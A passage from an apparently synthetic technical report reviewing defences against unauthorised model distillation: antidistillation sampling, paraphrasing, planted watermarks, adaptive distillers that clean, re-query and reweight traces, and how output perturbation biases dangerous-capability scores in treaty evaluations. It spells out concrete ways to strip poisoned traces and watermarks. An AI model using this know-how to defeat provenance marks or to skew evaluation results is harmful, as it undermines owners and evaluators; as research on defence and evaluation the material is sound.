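| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
| 5% wrong replies | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 |
| 15% wrong replies | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 |
| 30% wrong replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |
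| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 |

Removing the reasoning more than halved the maths score, and no other change lowered it nearly as much. A score near 67% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so most of the other differences in the maths column could be due to chance. In the programming column, the best student solved only eight more tasks than the worst. Planted errors steadily lowered the conversation score, but only by 0.57 points when almost a third of the replies were wrong.

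Jiang reports that the student trained without reasoning also scored well below the untrained Qwen model, and thinks it had learned to skip the intermediate steps. Ma and colleagues' answer-only students scored very low too, and Zhang and colleagues' results with R1 fit this pattern. So separate groups agree that students learn most of their mathematics from the reasoning.

Jiang suspects that these defences work poorly on code because a program already contains the logic of its solution. If so, withholding a model's reasoning may do little to hinder distillation during a hacking evaluation, since a student model could learn from the commands and scripts alone. Those are also the outputs the evaluator most needs to see.

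The experiment's setup limits what we can conclude from it. Jiang ran the teacher with long reasoning mode off, so its replies were short and a cut at 1,024 tokens removed little. The same cut would remove most of an R1 trace, which is much longer. The teacher and student also came from the same model family, which may make distillation easier. Removing the reasoning also severely lowered the teacher's own maths score, because the released reply contained only an answer.

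Jiang concludes that paraphrasing fails because any rewriting that keeps a reply correct and preserves its meaning also preserves its value for training. Ma and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their rewriter made replies less useful for training while keeping the answers correct and the arguments fairly coherent. But Jiang told the paraphraser to preserve the content, while Ma and colleagues searched for the instruction that hurt students most. Their rewriter was also about 17 times larger than Jiang's.

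The students may matter as well. Jiang's was already a capable instruction-following model, but Ma and colleagues also tested two stronger students and still found large losses. Both groups used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, but Ma and colleagues used a higher rank (a measure of the add-on's size), 128 against Jiang's 16, and a higher learning rate, 0.0005 against 0.0002. Gentler training keeps a student closer to where it started, so good and bad traces would both affect it less. Nobody has run the two defences on the same student with the same training, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes.

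### What companies do

Companies mostly use a milder form of withholding and release only a summary of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* calls this a commonly deployed protection, but warns that a summary can hide important steps and introduce claims that weren't in the original trace.

A summary gives a student model less than the full trace but more than Jiang's bare answers, and the customer usually also gets a worked reply. So Jiang's 31.4% doesn't show how well summaries protect a model.

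There is much less public evidence that companies alter text to mislead students. Jiang writes that some providers, without naming any of them, have explored paraphrasing, truncation and deliberate poisoning. In September the American agencies advised altering replies to suspected distillers, but that doesn't show that anyone was already doing so. Companies would have reason to keep quiet about it, because a defence like Ngo and Chattopadhyay's works best when the distiller thinks the replies are genuine.

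### Marking the text instead of spoiling it

An owner who can't stop a rival from learning may still want to prove that it happened. One standard tool is a watermark in the model's word choice. At each step, a secret key and the last few tokens select part of the vocabulary as a "green list", and the model slightly favours the tokens on it. Someone with the key can then count the green tokens in a text. If the list always covers a quarter of the vocabulary, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 14. Ordinary text would contain 300 or more about once in 8,000 tries.

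The owner wants to find this pattern in the student's writing as well as the teacher's, but it often doesn't carry over. When Ma and colleagues trained students on text with a watermark of this kind, they detected it in 88% of trials with a Qwen student, using 20 test prompts, but never with either of two Llama students. The watermark also cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 71.2%.

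*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), which shares several authors with the ADS paper, describes a method aimed at making the student more likely to learn the watermark. An ordinary watermark boosts every green token equally. This method keeps the ADS sampling rule, but instead of estimating how much training on each token would harm the proxy, it estimates how much that training would make the proxy write green tokens. This concentrates the changes on the tokens most likely to leave a trace in the student. Like ADS, the method needs a proxy that resembles the real student.

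Ma and colleagues use their rewriter to plant a secret association instead. The rewriter adds a meaningless equation, such as "x137 = 666", to one trace in ten, which doesn't lower the teacher's accuracy. The owner later gives the suspected student "x137 =" and checks whether it replies "666". With 20 queries, this test identified all three students in at least 99% of trials and wrongly flagged a clean model in at most 2%.

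In the running example, 500 of the 5,000 transcripts would contain the equation. The rival can still learn from everything else in those transcripts, so the marks can only deter a rival that expects to be caught and punished. The owner also has to be able to question the suspected model. Anyone can do that if the rival sells the model, but not if the rival keeps it for internal use. A treaty in which each side tests the other's models could help, because the owner could include the trigger among its test questions.

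## Do the defences hold against a distiller who adapts?

Most of the protection figures so far are for a passive distiller, which asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. A real distiller would probably read the answers first, and could delete a page of repeated characters or ask again when an answer was wrong. The classifier defences lost much of their effect once distillers adapted to them. Three groups have now tested language-model defences, mostly ADS, against distillers that adapt.

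### Describing the distiller

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without saying what the distiller is able to do. They describe a distiller by its query budget Q, its data budget D and its interface profile. Q is the total number of requests it can make, and D is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile covers everything else about its access:

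- what it can send, such as a system prompt, a temperature setting, several turns of conversation or the opening words of the model's reply
- what the provider does to the text on its way out, such as filtering or summarising it
- what it gets back, which may be text alone or text with probabilities

Work that the distiller does on its own computers counts against neither budget, because the owner has no way to limit it.

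Earlier papers treated Q and D as a single number by sending each prompt once. But a distiller can raise Q by paying for more requests or opening more accounts, while it can raise D only by finding more good problems. When Q is larger than D, the distiller can ask the same question several times and keep the best reply.

In the original ADS experiment, Q and D were both 5,231, and the distiller sent plain prompts and received plain text. In the running example, Q is 5,000, D is 500, and the interface is whatever the two parties agree on.

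### Cleaning the text

Libon and colleagues repeated the ADS experiment on GSM8K with the same teacher, proxy and student. They focused on settings where the teacher still scored at least 70%, since a provider would be unlikely to deploy anything worse. At the strong end of that range, ADS cut the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and a passive student's by about 40%, which left the student worse than if it had never trained on the traces.

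They then gave the distiller some ways to clean the traces before training. The simplest was to delete repetition. In one sample trace, the model correctly works out that Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then fills line after line with the same emoticon. Without the emoticons, the trace is a good worked solution. Deleting repetition raised the student above its untrained score at every setting in the range and required no extra requests.

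The distiller did better still when it also had another language model delete nonsense words. That model could only delete, so it couldn't add reasoning of its own. After both steps, the student lost about as much accuracy as the teacher did, so ADS no longer hurt the distiller more than it hurt the owner's customers. Having the student model rephrase the traces worked about as well in this range.

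Other kinds of cleaning, such as restoring conversational phrases like "let me think" or discarding traces with wrong answers, hardly helped. Deleting every word to which the student assigned a low probability made things worse, perhaps because those words include the ones it most needs to learn.

Allouah and colleagues tried a cruder filter on the same teacher and student, discarding every trace that contained an unexpected script or repeated one token more than eight times in a row. This raised the passive student's accuracy by only 2.6 points for ADS and 5.5 for Product-of-Experts. The two results probably differ because they discarded whole traces, including any sound reasoning before the junk, while Libon and colleagues cut out only the junk.

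### Asking again

Libon and colleagues also let the distiller retry a problem up to twice when the answer was wrong. With Q still equal to D, this gained almost nothing, because each retry used up a request that would have covered a new problem. When they raised Q to 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times D, the student's accuracy rose steadily. At the three mildest settings, a Q of twice D was enough to bring the student almost level with one trained on ordinary text. The training set still had one trace per problem, but more of the traces were correct.

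It isn't obvious which budget is the right one to assume. Libon and colleagues suggest working it out from what the defence costs an honest user. A customer whose model gives more wrong answers than before will ask more often, and a distiller can hardly be held to a lower limit than a customer. They set

Q = D × (average number of attempts needed to get a correct answer)

and call this the matched-utility budget. If a problem has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, a user needs 1.1 attempts on average, and at 50% a user needs two. A set made up half of each kind gives the model an accuracy of 70% and a matched budget of about 1.56 times D. Stronger perturbation lowers the success rates and so entitles the distiller to more requests. At the stronger settings in the 70%-and-above range, the matched budget brought the student nearly all the way back.

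They estimated that result from the budgets they tested and did not run the matched budget. They counted only problems that the altered teacher solved within 16 attempts, which made up more than 90% of the problems in this range, so the true budget would be somewhat larger. Repeating requests to an unperturbed teacher made almost no difference to the student, which suggests that the repeats mainly repaired the damage from ADS.

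Repeated requests stop helping the distiller when the perturbation is strong enough. At λ = 0.182, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems within 16 attempts. At the strongest setting, a distiller with four times as many requests as problems did no better than one with a single request per problem, because the model rarely wrote a usable trace. Perturbation this strong protects the model, but it also makes the text unusable for customers and evaluators.

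### Choosing how the reply begins

Some services, such as DeepSeek, let a user write the first words of the model's reply for the model to continue. Anthropic used to offer this but has removed it from its recent models. When Libon and colleagues fixed just one ordinary word at the start of every reply, the student gained about five more points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, it almost matched a student of the unperturbed teacher across the whole range.

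One word can do this because ADS has the most influence where the teacher is least confident. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "so" a probability of 0.70, and λ = 0.5 was enough to make "then" more likely than "so". If the teacher had given "so" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each, the same λ and harm estimates would have left "so" at 0.94. Libon and colleagues found that a fixed opening made the teacher more confident in the words that followed, so ADS changed the teacher's first choice less often. Much of the junk in ADS text appears at the start of a trace or a paragraph, where many continuations are reasonable.

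Libon and colleagues varied only a few things about one defence, ADS, on one set of easy problems, and they weren't looking for the best possible attack. They didn't test system prompts, sampling settings, tools or multi-turn conversations, though they expect anything that makes the model's next word more predictable to weaken ADS in the same way.

### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues asked how a distiller should use a fixed pile of traces if it can't ask for any more. Their answer comes from the game behind Product-of-Experts. Write C for the clean model's distribution over whole replies, R for the released distribution, and E for the one that the student effectively trains on once the distiller has given some traces more weight than others. Let v(y) be the value of reply y to the distiller, meaning how much training on it helps the student. The owner chooses R and the distiller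 then chooses E:

min over R, max over E, of the average of v(y) with y drawn from E

subject to KL(R ‖ C) ≤ ε and KL(E ‖ R) ≤ ρ

Both limits are averages over prompts. The owner's budget ε caps how far the released text may drift from what the clean model would write. The distiller's budget ρ caps how selective it can be, and a passive distiller has ρ = 0. The distiller can favour some released replies over others but cannot add new ones, because the KL divergence from R is infinite if E puts any weight on a reply that R never produces.

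For a fixed opponent, each side has a simple best response:

distiller: E(y) ∝ R(y) · exp( η · v(y) )

owner: R(y) ∝ C(y) · exp( −λ · v(y) )

The numbers η and λ are as large as the budgets allow. To see why the distiller's rule is best, call the distribution it gives E*, and let Z be the total that rescales it to add up to 1. For any other choice E, expanding KL(E ‖ E*) and rearranging gives

average of v under E − KL(E ‖ R) / η = ( log Z − KL(E ‖ E*) ) / η

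The left side is the distiller's gain minus a penalty for being selective. On the right, only KL(E ‖ E*) depends on E, and its minimum, zero, occurs when E equals E*. The owner's rule follows from the same argument with the sign of v reversed.

Suppose the clean model writes three replies equally often, with values of +2, 0 and −2. A distiller with η = 0.5 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which raises the average value from 0 to 1.15 and uses 0.27 nats of its budget. An owner with λ = 0.5 would release the replies with the same probabilities in reverse order: 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

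If this distiller receives text from this owner, its weights cancel the owner's exactly, and it trains on one third of each. Substituting one formula into the other gives E(y) ∝ C(y) · exp((η − λ) · v(y)), so a distiller that agrees with the owner about the value of each reply and is equally selective (η = λ) recovers the clean distribution. In practice it would recover less, because it needs enough replies for the ones the owner suppressed to turn up, and reweighting can't repair a trace that contains both good reasoning and junk.

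### Where antidistillation sampling fits

ADS is the owner's best response for one particular choice of v. Let ∇ℓ be the direction that raises a student's loss on the protected task, as before, and set

v(y) = −⟨ ∇ℓ, ∇log p(y) ⟩

This is positive when training on y would lower the loss. The owner's rule then becomes

R(y) ∝ C(y) · exp( λ · ⟨ ∇ℓ, ∇log p(y) ⟩ )

which is the ADS sampling rule, applied to a whole reply at once. Real ADS applies it token by token, because nobody can score every possible reply.

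Both best responses assume that the other side's strategy is fixed. An owner that expects its distiller to reweight should choose differently. Allouah and colleagues proved that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies, and that when η is finite the owner should minimise the logarithm of the average of exp(η · v(y)) instead of the average of v(y). Suppose one owner always releases replies of value 0, while another releases +2 half the time and −2 half the time. The averages are equal, but with η = 0.5 the new measure is 0 for the first owner and 0.43 for the second, because the distiller will give more weight to the +2 replies. Neither ADS nor Product-of-Experts takes this into account.

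To test a distiller who adapts, Allouah and colleagues trained a student that uses some held-back problems to estimate how much each trace in a small batch would help, then learns more from the helpful ones. ADS makes the same calculation with the sign reversed, but the owner makes it once on a proxy, while the distiller makes it on the real student at every step. The table compares this student with a passive one trained on the same traces.

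| Test | Teacher's sampling | Teacher | Passive student | Reweighting student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH | Ordinary | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% |

Against ADS, the reweighting student scored about 50% higher than the passive student on both GSM8K and MATH, in relative terms. Against Product-of-Experts, it scored 26% higher on GSM8K and 44% higher on MATH. Reweighting did not help a student of the ordinary teacher, so the gain seems to come from avoiding the poisoned traces.

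On GSM8K, ADS lowered the score of the student trained with reweighting by only five points, and lowered the teacher's by the same amount. Product-of-Experts lowered the student's score by seven points and the teacher's by about six. When Allouah and colleagues used a smaller proxy and retuned ADS to match, reweighting still gained the student 12 points.

Allouah and colleagues point out that these are lower bounds, because their student neither cleaned the traces nor requested more. None of the three groups combined reweighting with cleaning and repeated requests, so their combined effect is unknown.

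### Training further with reinforcement learning

A capable distiller would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues say that all the previous studies they know of, including tests in Anthropic's risk report, measured the student as soon as distillation ended. So they tested whether ADS still made a difference after reinforcement learning.

They distilled a 0.5-billion-parameter student from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, using ADS at strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. They tested the first two strengths again with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives each student's average score on three sets of mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

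| Student distilled on | 0.5B, before RL | 0.5B, after RL | 3B, before RL | 3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Clean traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| ADS, teacher down 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| ADS, teacher down 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| ADS, teacher down 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

With the smaller student, reinforcement learning closed the gap at the two milder strengths. At one of them, the student went from 7.3 points behind to 0.7 points ahead. The harm lasted at the highest strength, but Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the student's very bad teacher.

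However, a small student that went straight to reinforcement learning reached 40.3%, and one that first trained on clean traces reached 40.6%. Clean traces therefore added only 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs (a similar run elsewhere in the paper reached 41.6%). ADS is meant to remove what a distiller gains from the traces, and here there was almost no gain to remove. The result does show that the poison doesn't do lasting damage at these strengths.

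The defence did hold with the larger student, for which clean traces added 3.6 points to the score after reinforcement learning. Students of the ADS teachers finished about six points behind the student of the clean teacher, and also below the student trained without distillation. The second comparison is rough, because the no-distillation score seems to come from a run on easier training questions.

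Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the larger student may simply have had a worse teacher. This is hard to judge because they didn't train a student on a teacher weakened to the same degree by other means, such as a higher temperature. They also found that ADS had no effect on the larger student until the teacher lost at least 10% of its accuracy, which they think is too much for a commercial service to accept.

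The evidence that reinforcement learning defeats ADS comes from one very small student, and the evidence from a larger one suggests the opposite. Both students were tiny by the standards of a rival laboratory, and all the tests were in mathematics. A frontier developer's student would also start from a much higher level, and it's unclear whether it would gain more or less from the traces.

Javaheri and colleagues also report that students trained with the help of the reasoning summaries that commercial services publish did about as well, after reinforcement learning, as students trained on full traces. They conclude that a defence is unlikely to hold if the released text still carries the content of the reasoning, because the traces only have to get the student started. Legitimate readers need that content too, so an owner can't remove it without making the text worse for everyone.

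### Defences that survived

Defenders have run few tests of their own methods against a distiller who adapts. Allouah and colleagues note that nobody had tested DOGe, the rewriting methods or the method that blurs probabilities against a student that reweights its traces by value.

Ma and colleagues, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tested two ways a distiller might adapt to their jargon-filled rewrites. The distiller either paraphrased the traces with a small paraphrasing program before training, or used a training method that gives more weight to the key steps of an argument. Both produced a worse student than ordinary training on the rewrites. They think paraphrasing destroyed what structure the traces still had. They didn't test reinforcement learning.

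Allouah and colleagues then looked at the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published for training. The median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, and 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer. That left hardly anything to paraphrase or weight, which would explain why neither response worked and why students trained on the rewrites scored only a little better than students trained on bare answers.

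The favourable ratings for that method's text came from a sample of MATH problems. On GSM8K, where the method protected best, an evaluator would usually have had no reasoning to read. The defence held there, but apparently by withholding the reasoning, which an owner could do without a second language model.

Ma and colleagues' watermark, the meaningless equation planted in one trace in ten, did better. They tried to remove it by deleting the text around every equals sign, by paraphrasing, and with a method designed to strip statistical watermarks. They could still detect it after all three, and each attempt lowered the student's accuracy. Deletion, which also removes much of the arithmetic, lowered it most. The distiller in these tests didn't know what the planted text was.

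### What a test-setter is entitled to

An evaluator that is also a distiller can get the access that weakened these defences without breaking any rules, because a good test requires most of that access. The table compares such an evaluator with the distillers in the ADS experiments.

| | Original ADS test | Largest test by Libon and colleagues | Evaluator in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
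| Different problems (D) | 5,231 | 5,231 | 500 |
| Requests per problem (Q/D) | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Uses the correct answers | no | yes | yes, it wrote them |
| Chooses the problems | no, public set | no, public set | yes |
| Can set how the reply begins | no | yes, one word | if the parties agree |

An evaluator may reasonably make ten attempts at each item to learn how often a model succeeds, or whether it can succeed at all. Libon and colleagues tried at most four. Ten attempts would also suit a reweighting student better than the single trace per problem that Allouah and colleagues had, because the distiller could favour the best solutions to the same problem instead of only favouring some problems over others.

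Repeated attempts help the distiller less on hard items, however. Suppose that perturbation lowers the model's chance of solving an item from 50% to 40%. The chance of at least one correct transcript in ten attempts falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%, so the distiller loses very little. If perturbation lowers the chance of solving a harder item from 20% to 10%, the chance of at least one correct transcript in ten attempts falls from 89% to 65%. Perturbation therefore still protects the owner on the items hardest for its model, which may be the ones a rival most wants to see solved.

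But the evaluator has a legitimate reason to ask for more attempts on those items. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, it needs 14 attempts when the model succeeds 20% of the time and 29 when it succeeds 10% of the time. The argument for the matched-utility budget applies here too, because a conscientious evaluator can justify more attempts when the owner perturbs more strongly, and the extra attempts undo some of the protection.

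The same thing happens with the number of problems. In the example, the data budget D of 500 is the owner's best protection, because an ordinary distiller can get round a small D only by finding more good problems. But an evaluator has a sound statistical reason to ask for 2,000 problems, since that would halve the standard error, and it would also quadruple the evaluator's data budget.

The evaluator will probably also know which defence it faces. In the enclave procedure of Trask and colleagues, each side reviews the other's code before the test begins, and that code would include the perturbation. The owner might be allowed to black out the details of the proxy student, but a distiller that knows it is receiving ADS text still knows what kind of junk to remove and how the owner has ranked the traces. A commercial provider, by contrast, can keep some defences secret. According to Libon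 and colleagues, a source-code leak revealed that Anthropic silently added fabricated tool definitions to sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code.

The owner also can't rely on the kind of defence that Javaheri and colleagues think most promising, which is to look for distillation across many related requests. That might catch a distiller hiding among a provider's customers, but in an evaluation all 5,000 requests come openly from one party that has permission to make them.

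A treaty could cut some of this access without weakening the test much. The evaluator may not need to control the opening words of the reply, provided that the grader can still parse the answers. The parties could also run ten attempts at each item and release only one or two, because the number of transcripts that leave the enclave matters more to a distiller than the number of attempts inside it. But the evaluator has to choose the questions and know the answers, and it has to read some of the reasoning if it is to check the grading. Cleaning and reweighting require only this access, and in the ADS tests they recovered most of what a passive student had lost on GSM8K.

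## Does perturbation change the capability that is measured?

Whenever the tested party alters a model's outputs before the grader sees them, the evaluator needs to know how the perturbation affects the score as well as how it affects a student model trained on those outputs.

The bias is the perturbed model's expected score minus the clean model's:

bias = average over items of ( p̃ᵢ − pᵢ )

pᵢ is the clean model's chance of solving item i on one attempt, and p̃ᵢ is the perturbed model's chance. In the running example, the clean model averages 52%, so if perturbation lowers the average to 48%, the bias is −4 percentage points.

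### Which way the bias goes

Developers train a model so that the words it is most likely to produce tend to lead to right answers. Perturbation moves its output away from some of those words for reasons unrelated to the answer. Most problems have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a random change nearly always makes a right answer wrong and usually leaves a wrong answer wrong. Perturbation therefore usually biases measured capability downward.

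Perturbation can also raise a model's score, as when Ma and colleagues' rewriter corrected some of their teacher's mistakes. An upward bias could lead to safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. A downward bias can cause a missed detection, in which a model scores below a danger threshold even though its unperturbed ability is above it.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and the standard error of the score is 1.5 points, which is within the range for the running example. A model with a clean average of 52% would reach the threshold about 91% of the time, but only about 9% of the time if perturbation biased its score by −4 points. A model with a clean average of 55% would almost always reach the threshold without perturbation, but only about 75% of the time with the same bias.

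### How much accuracy the teacher loses

Researchers who test these defences report the teacher's accuracy because the owner's customers care about it. These figures also give a rough estimate of the bias, at least on the fairly easy tests the researchers used.

Savani and colleagues varied the strength of ADS from settings where the teacher lost one point on GSM8K to settings where it scored under 30%. They suggested that losses of up to five points might be the most practical. Libon and colleagues use "high-utility regime" for every setting where the teacher keeps at least 70%. That term may be fair for a homework-help service, but a 20-point bias would make most threshold tests useless.

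Javaheri and colleagues chose perturbation strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. The same relative losses would lower the running example's clean score of 52% to 46.8%, 36.4% and 7.3%. Even the smallest loss would put the model below the 50% threshold.

Weaker settings had no effect on the larger student, so in that set-up an owner who kept the teacher's loss well below 10% got no protection.

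Measurements by Dao and colleagues suggest that an evaluator couldn't correct the score on a secret test by measuring the bias once on a public test and adding it back. They ran ADS at the same four strengths on three tests. Each cell in the table gives the teacher's accuracy, then a language model's rating of its text's fluency, out of 100.

| λ | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 89.4% / 97 | 59.2% / 92 | 70.0% / 88 |
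| 0.016 | 89.2% / 96 | 58.2% / 86 | 69.5% / 88 |
| 0.024 | 84.5% / 88 | 57.9% / 86 | 68.0% / 87 |
| 0.032 | 79.1% / 65 | 58.8% / 86 | 65.4% / 71 |
| 0.040 | 66.3% / 37 | 59.9% / 85 | 62.3% / 43 |

(The GSM8K figures are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs. The last row also uses a slightly higher temperature, 1.0 instead of 0.9.)

The strongest setting lowered the teacher's score by 23 points on GSM8K and about eight on MMLU, but did not lower it on MATH. The fluency ratings suggest this is because the text on MATH hardly changed as λ rose. The owner computes ∇ℓ separately for each task, so the same λ can change the outputs a lot on one test and very little on another. Students of the perturbed teacher scored between 13% and 14% on MATH at every strength, about the same as students of the ordinary teacher. On MMLU, the strongest setting lowered the student's score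 by almost exactly as much as the teacher's.

The bias can also vary between versions of the same defence. When Dao and colleagues reproduced DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer, some runs collapsed to about 31% on GSM8K, while usable versions scored between 83% and 87%. An evaluator who knew only that the owner had used DOGe could say little about the size of the bias.

### Losses from rewriting and cutting

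Jiang measured the teacher's losses under a different set of defences, all of which change the reply after the model has written it. The measure, which Jiang calls distillation cost, is the share of the teacher's score that a defence destroys:

cost = 1 − (score of defended replies) / (score of original replies)

Without any defence, the teacher scored 78.4% on competition mathematics, 98.8% on programming tasks and 8.44 out of 10 on conversation.

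| Released reply | Loss in maths | Loss in programming | Loss in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | about 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 0% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 7.9% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% wrong replies | 3.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 15% wrong replies | 12.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 30% wrong replies | 23.5% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 83.9% | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 13.0% | 0% | 0.9% |
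| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 4.1% | 0% | 0.2% |

Even a light paraphrase lowered the programming score by about 9%. Jiang found that the paraphraser renamed variables, restructured the logic or broke edge cases, although it was instructed to keep the code correct. Paraphrasing at the two milder strengths did not lower the mathematics score. The students learned as much from paraphrased replies as from the originals, so paraphrasing did not hinder distillation, and an evaluator who graded the paraphrased code would have underrated the model.

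Planted errors had the opposite effect, cutting the maths score roughly in proportion to their number but hardly changing the programming score. Jiang thinks the teacher is so good at the programming tasks that code it wrote to be wrong often still passed the tests.

Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. The grader checks only the final answer, which removing the reasoning shouldn't change, so the program that stripped the reasoning may also have lost or damaged many of the answers. If so, most of the drop reflects the filter and not the model's ability. Graders in a real evaluation could likewise underestimate a model's ability if its owner filtered the text before they saw it.

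### When the scoring rescues a broken reply

The published accuracy figures for ADS probably understate how much the perturbation would lower a score on some other kinds of test, because of how the researchers collect the answers. Savani and colleagues score a reply in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and solution, up to 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and MMLU or 2,048 on MATH.
2. The scoring program adds a "Final Answer" heading and the opening of a box for the answer.
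3. The model continues for up to 32 more tokens.
4. The program grades whatever the model put in the box.

Dao and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, call the second step answer forcing. It stops formatting differences from affecting the comparison between methods, but it also extracts an answer even from a reply that never reached one.

Savani and colleagues give an example from a setting where the teacher scored about 28%. The problem asks how many beetles the birds in a forest eat each day, given how many birds each snake eats and how many snakes each jaguar eats. Most of the ADS trace is fragments of English and Chinese. It becomes partly readable near the end, but breaks off while calculating how many birds the snakes eat. The program then adds the heading and the box, and the model fills in the correct answer, 1,080.

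In another example, from Dao and colleagues, the model calculates that a party will need $15 worth of jelly, then writes the same Chinese character about 900 times. Answer forcing recovers the 15. A customer, who doesn't get the added box, would see a sensible start followed by the repeated character, with no final answer.

The fluency ratings suggest that forced answers can stay fairly accurate even when the text is very poor. Dao and colleagues also tested ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5, which makes a model's word choice very random. On MMLU the teacher's fluency fell from 88 to 24, yet its accuracy fell only from 70% to 64%. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model may have known many of the answers without reasoning. In that case the score is weak evidence of how well the model can still work through a problem.

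It is hard to say how much lost accuracy answer forcing hides. Suppose one ADS reply in ten got stuck in a repetition loop before it reached an answer, and loops were equally common among replies that would have been right and wrong. A teacher that scored 82% with answer forcing would score about 74% without it. The losses of 10%, 30% and 86% that Javaheri and colleagues report probably have the same problem, because they took those figures from the ADS software.

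An evaluator could use answer forcing too. On a test with short answers, this would be good elicitation and would shrink the bias. But it only works when the model can state its result in a few tokens. It wouldn't work on a hacking test, where the result is a working sequence of commands, or on a programming test, where the result is a program.

### How small losses grow

Most of the tests behind these figures require short solutions, but a small loss per step can compound into a large loss on a task with many steps. If a model must get n steps right and succeeds at each with probability s, it completes the task with probability sⁿ.

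| Steps | s = 0.98 | s = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 20 | 67% | 44% |
| 100 | 13% | 2% |

With 20 steps, a loss of two points per step becomes a loss of 23 points on the whole task. The five-step row is close to what Allouah and colleagues measured on GSM8K, where ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87% to 82%. If a treaty evaluation used tasks twenty times as long as a GSM8K problem, and the same arithmetic held, a model that fell from 90% to 82% on GSM8K would fall from 12% to 2% on the long tasks. Even a fall from 90% to 89% on GSM8K would become a fall from 12% to about 10%.

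These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Agents often do recover, for instance by trying another command when one returns an error. If the model caught and fixed half of its failed steps in the 20-step task, the two success rates would be 82% and 67%, a smaller gap but still 15 points. However, the perturbation also applies while the model diagnoses the error, so the perturbed model may recover less often than the clean one.

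Perturbation has a similar effect when evaluators allow repeated attempts. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often give a model several tries because they want to know whether it can do something at all. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If perturbation lowers the rate to 3%, the chance falls to 26%. The evaluator could restore the 40% chance by allowing 17 attempts, but only if they knew how much the perturbation had lowered the success rate.

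### Could an evaluator see the bias?

An evaluator that runs both versions of the model can compare their scores, but it needs many items to see a small difference. A standard formula gives the number of items for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The evaluator needs about 14,700 items for each version to tell 90% from 89%, and about 2,450 to tell 52% from 48%.

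With 500 items and one attempt at each, the evaluator could reliably detect only a drop of about six points or more from a score of 90%, or about nine or more from 52%. A pilot of that size could therefore find no significant difference between the two versions even if perturbation lowered the model's score by several points. Such a result would not justify a tested party's claim that perturbation causes no bias.

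Small losses are hard to detect in the research papers too. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so a one-point drop from 90% is smaller than the standard error of the comparison. Savani and colleagues drew smooth curves through their results at many settings, which pools the data and makes the drop from 90% to 89% more credible than a single comparison would. At the mildest strength Dao and colleagues tested, the teacher averaged 89.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 89.4% and a standard deviation of 1.3 for ordinary sampling. A real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed in those results.

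The noise is greater on harder questions. On GPQA, Dao and colleagues' teacher scored 33%, 37%, 40% and 32% under ordinary sampling as they raised the temperature. Under ADS it scored 37%, 35%, 32% and 38% as they raised the strength, so its best ADS score came at the setting that did the most damage on GSM8K. Of these benchmarks, GPQA is the closest to a test of dangerous scientific knowledge, but its scores varied too much to show whether ADS biased them.

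The evaluator can detect smaller biases by repeating the same items. If both versions make ten attempts at each of the 500 items, the difficulty of the items cancels out, and the standard error of the difference is at most about one point. The evaluator could then clearly detect a four-point bias, but not a one-point bias. This comparison requires a clean run on the evaluator's own questions, however. If the parties can arrange one inside the enclave, they already have the clean score, and the next section considers whether they could use it directly.

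### Which tests would suffer most

The published experiments on ADS cover mathematics, multiple-choice questions and graduate-level science questions. None appears to have measured how ADS changes a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or planning laboratory work. The bias on the tests that matter most to a treaty must therefore be inferred.

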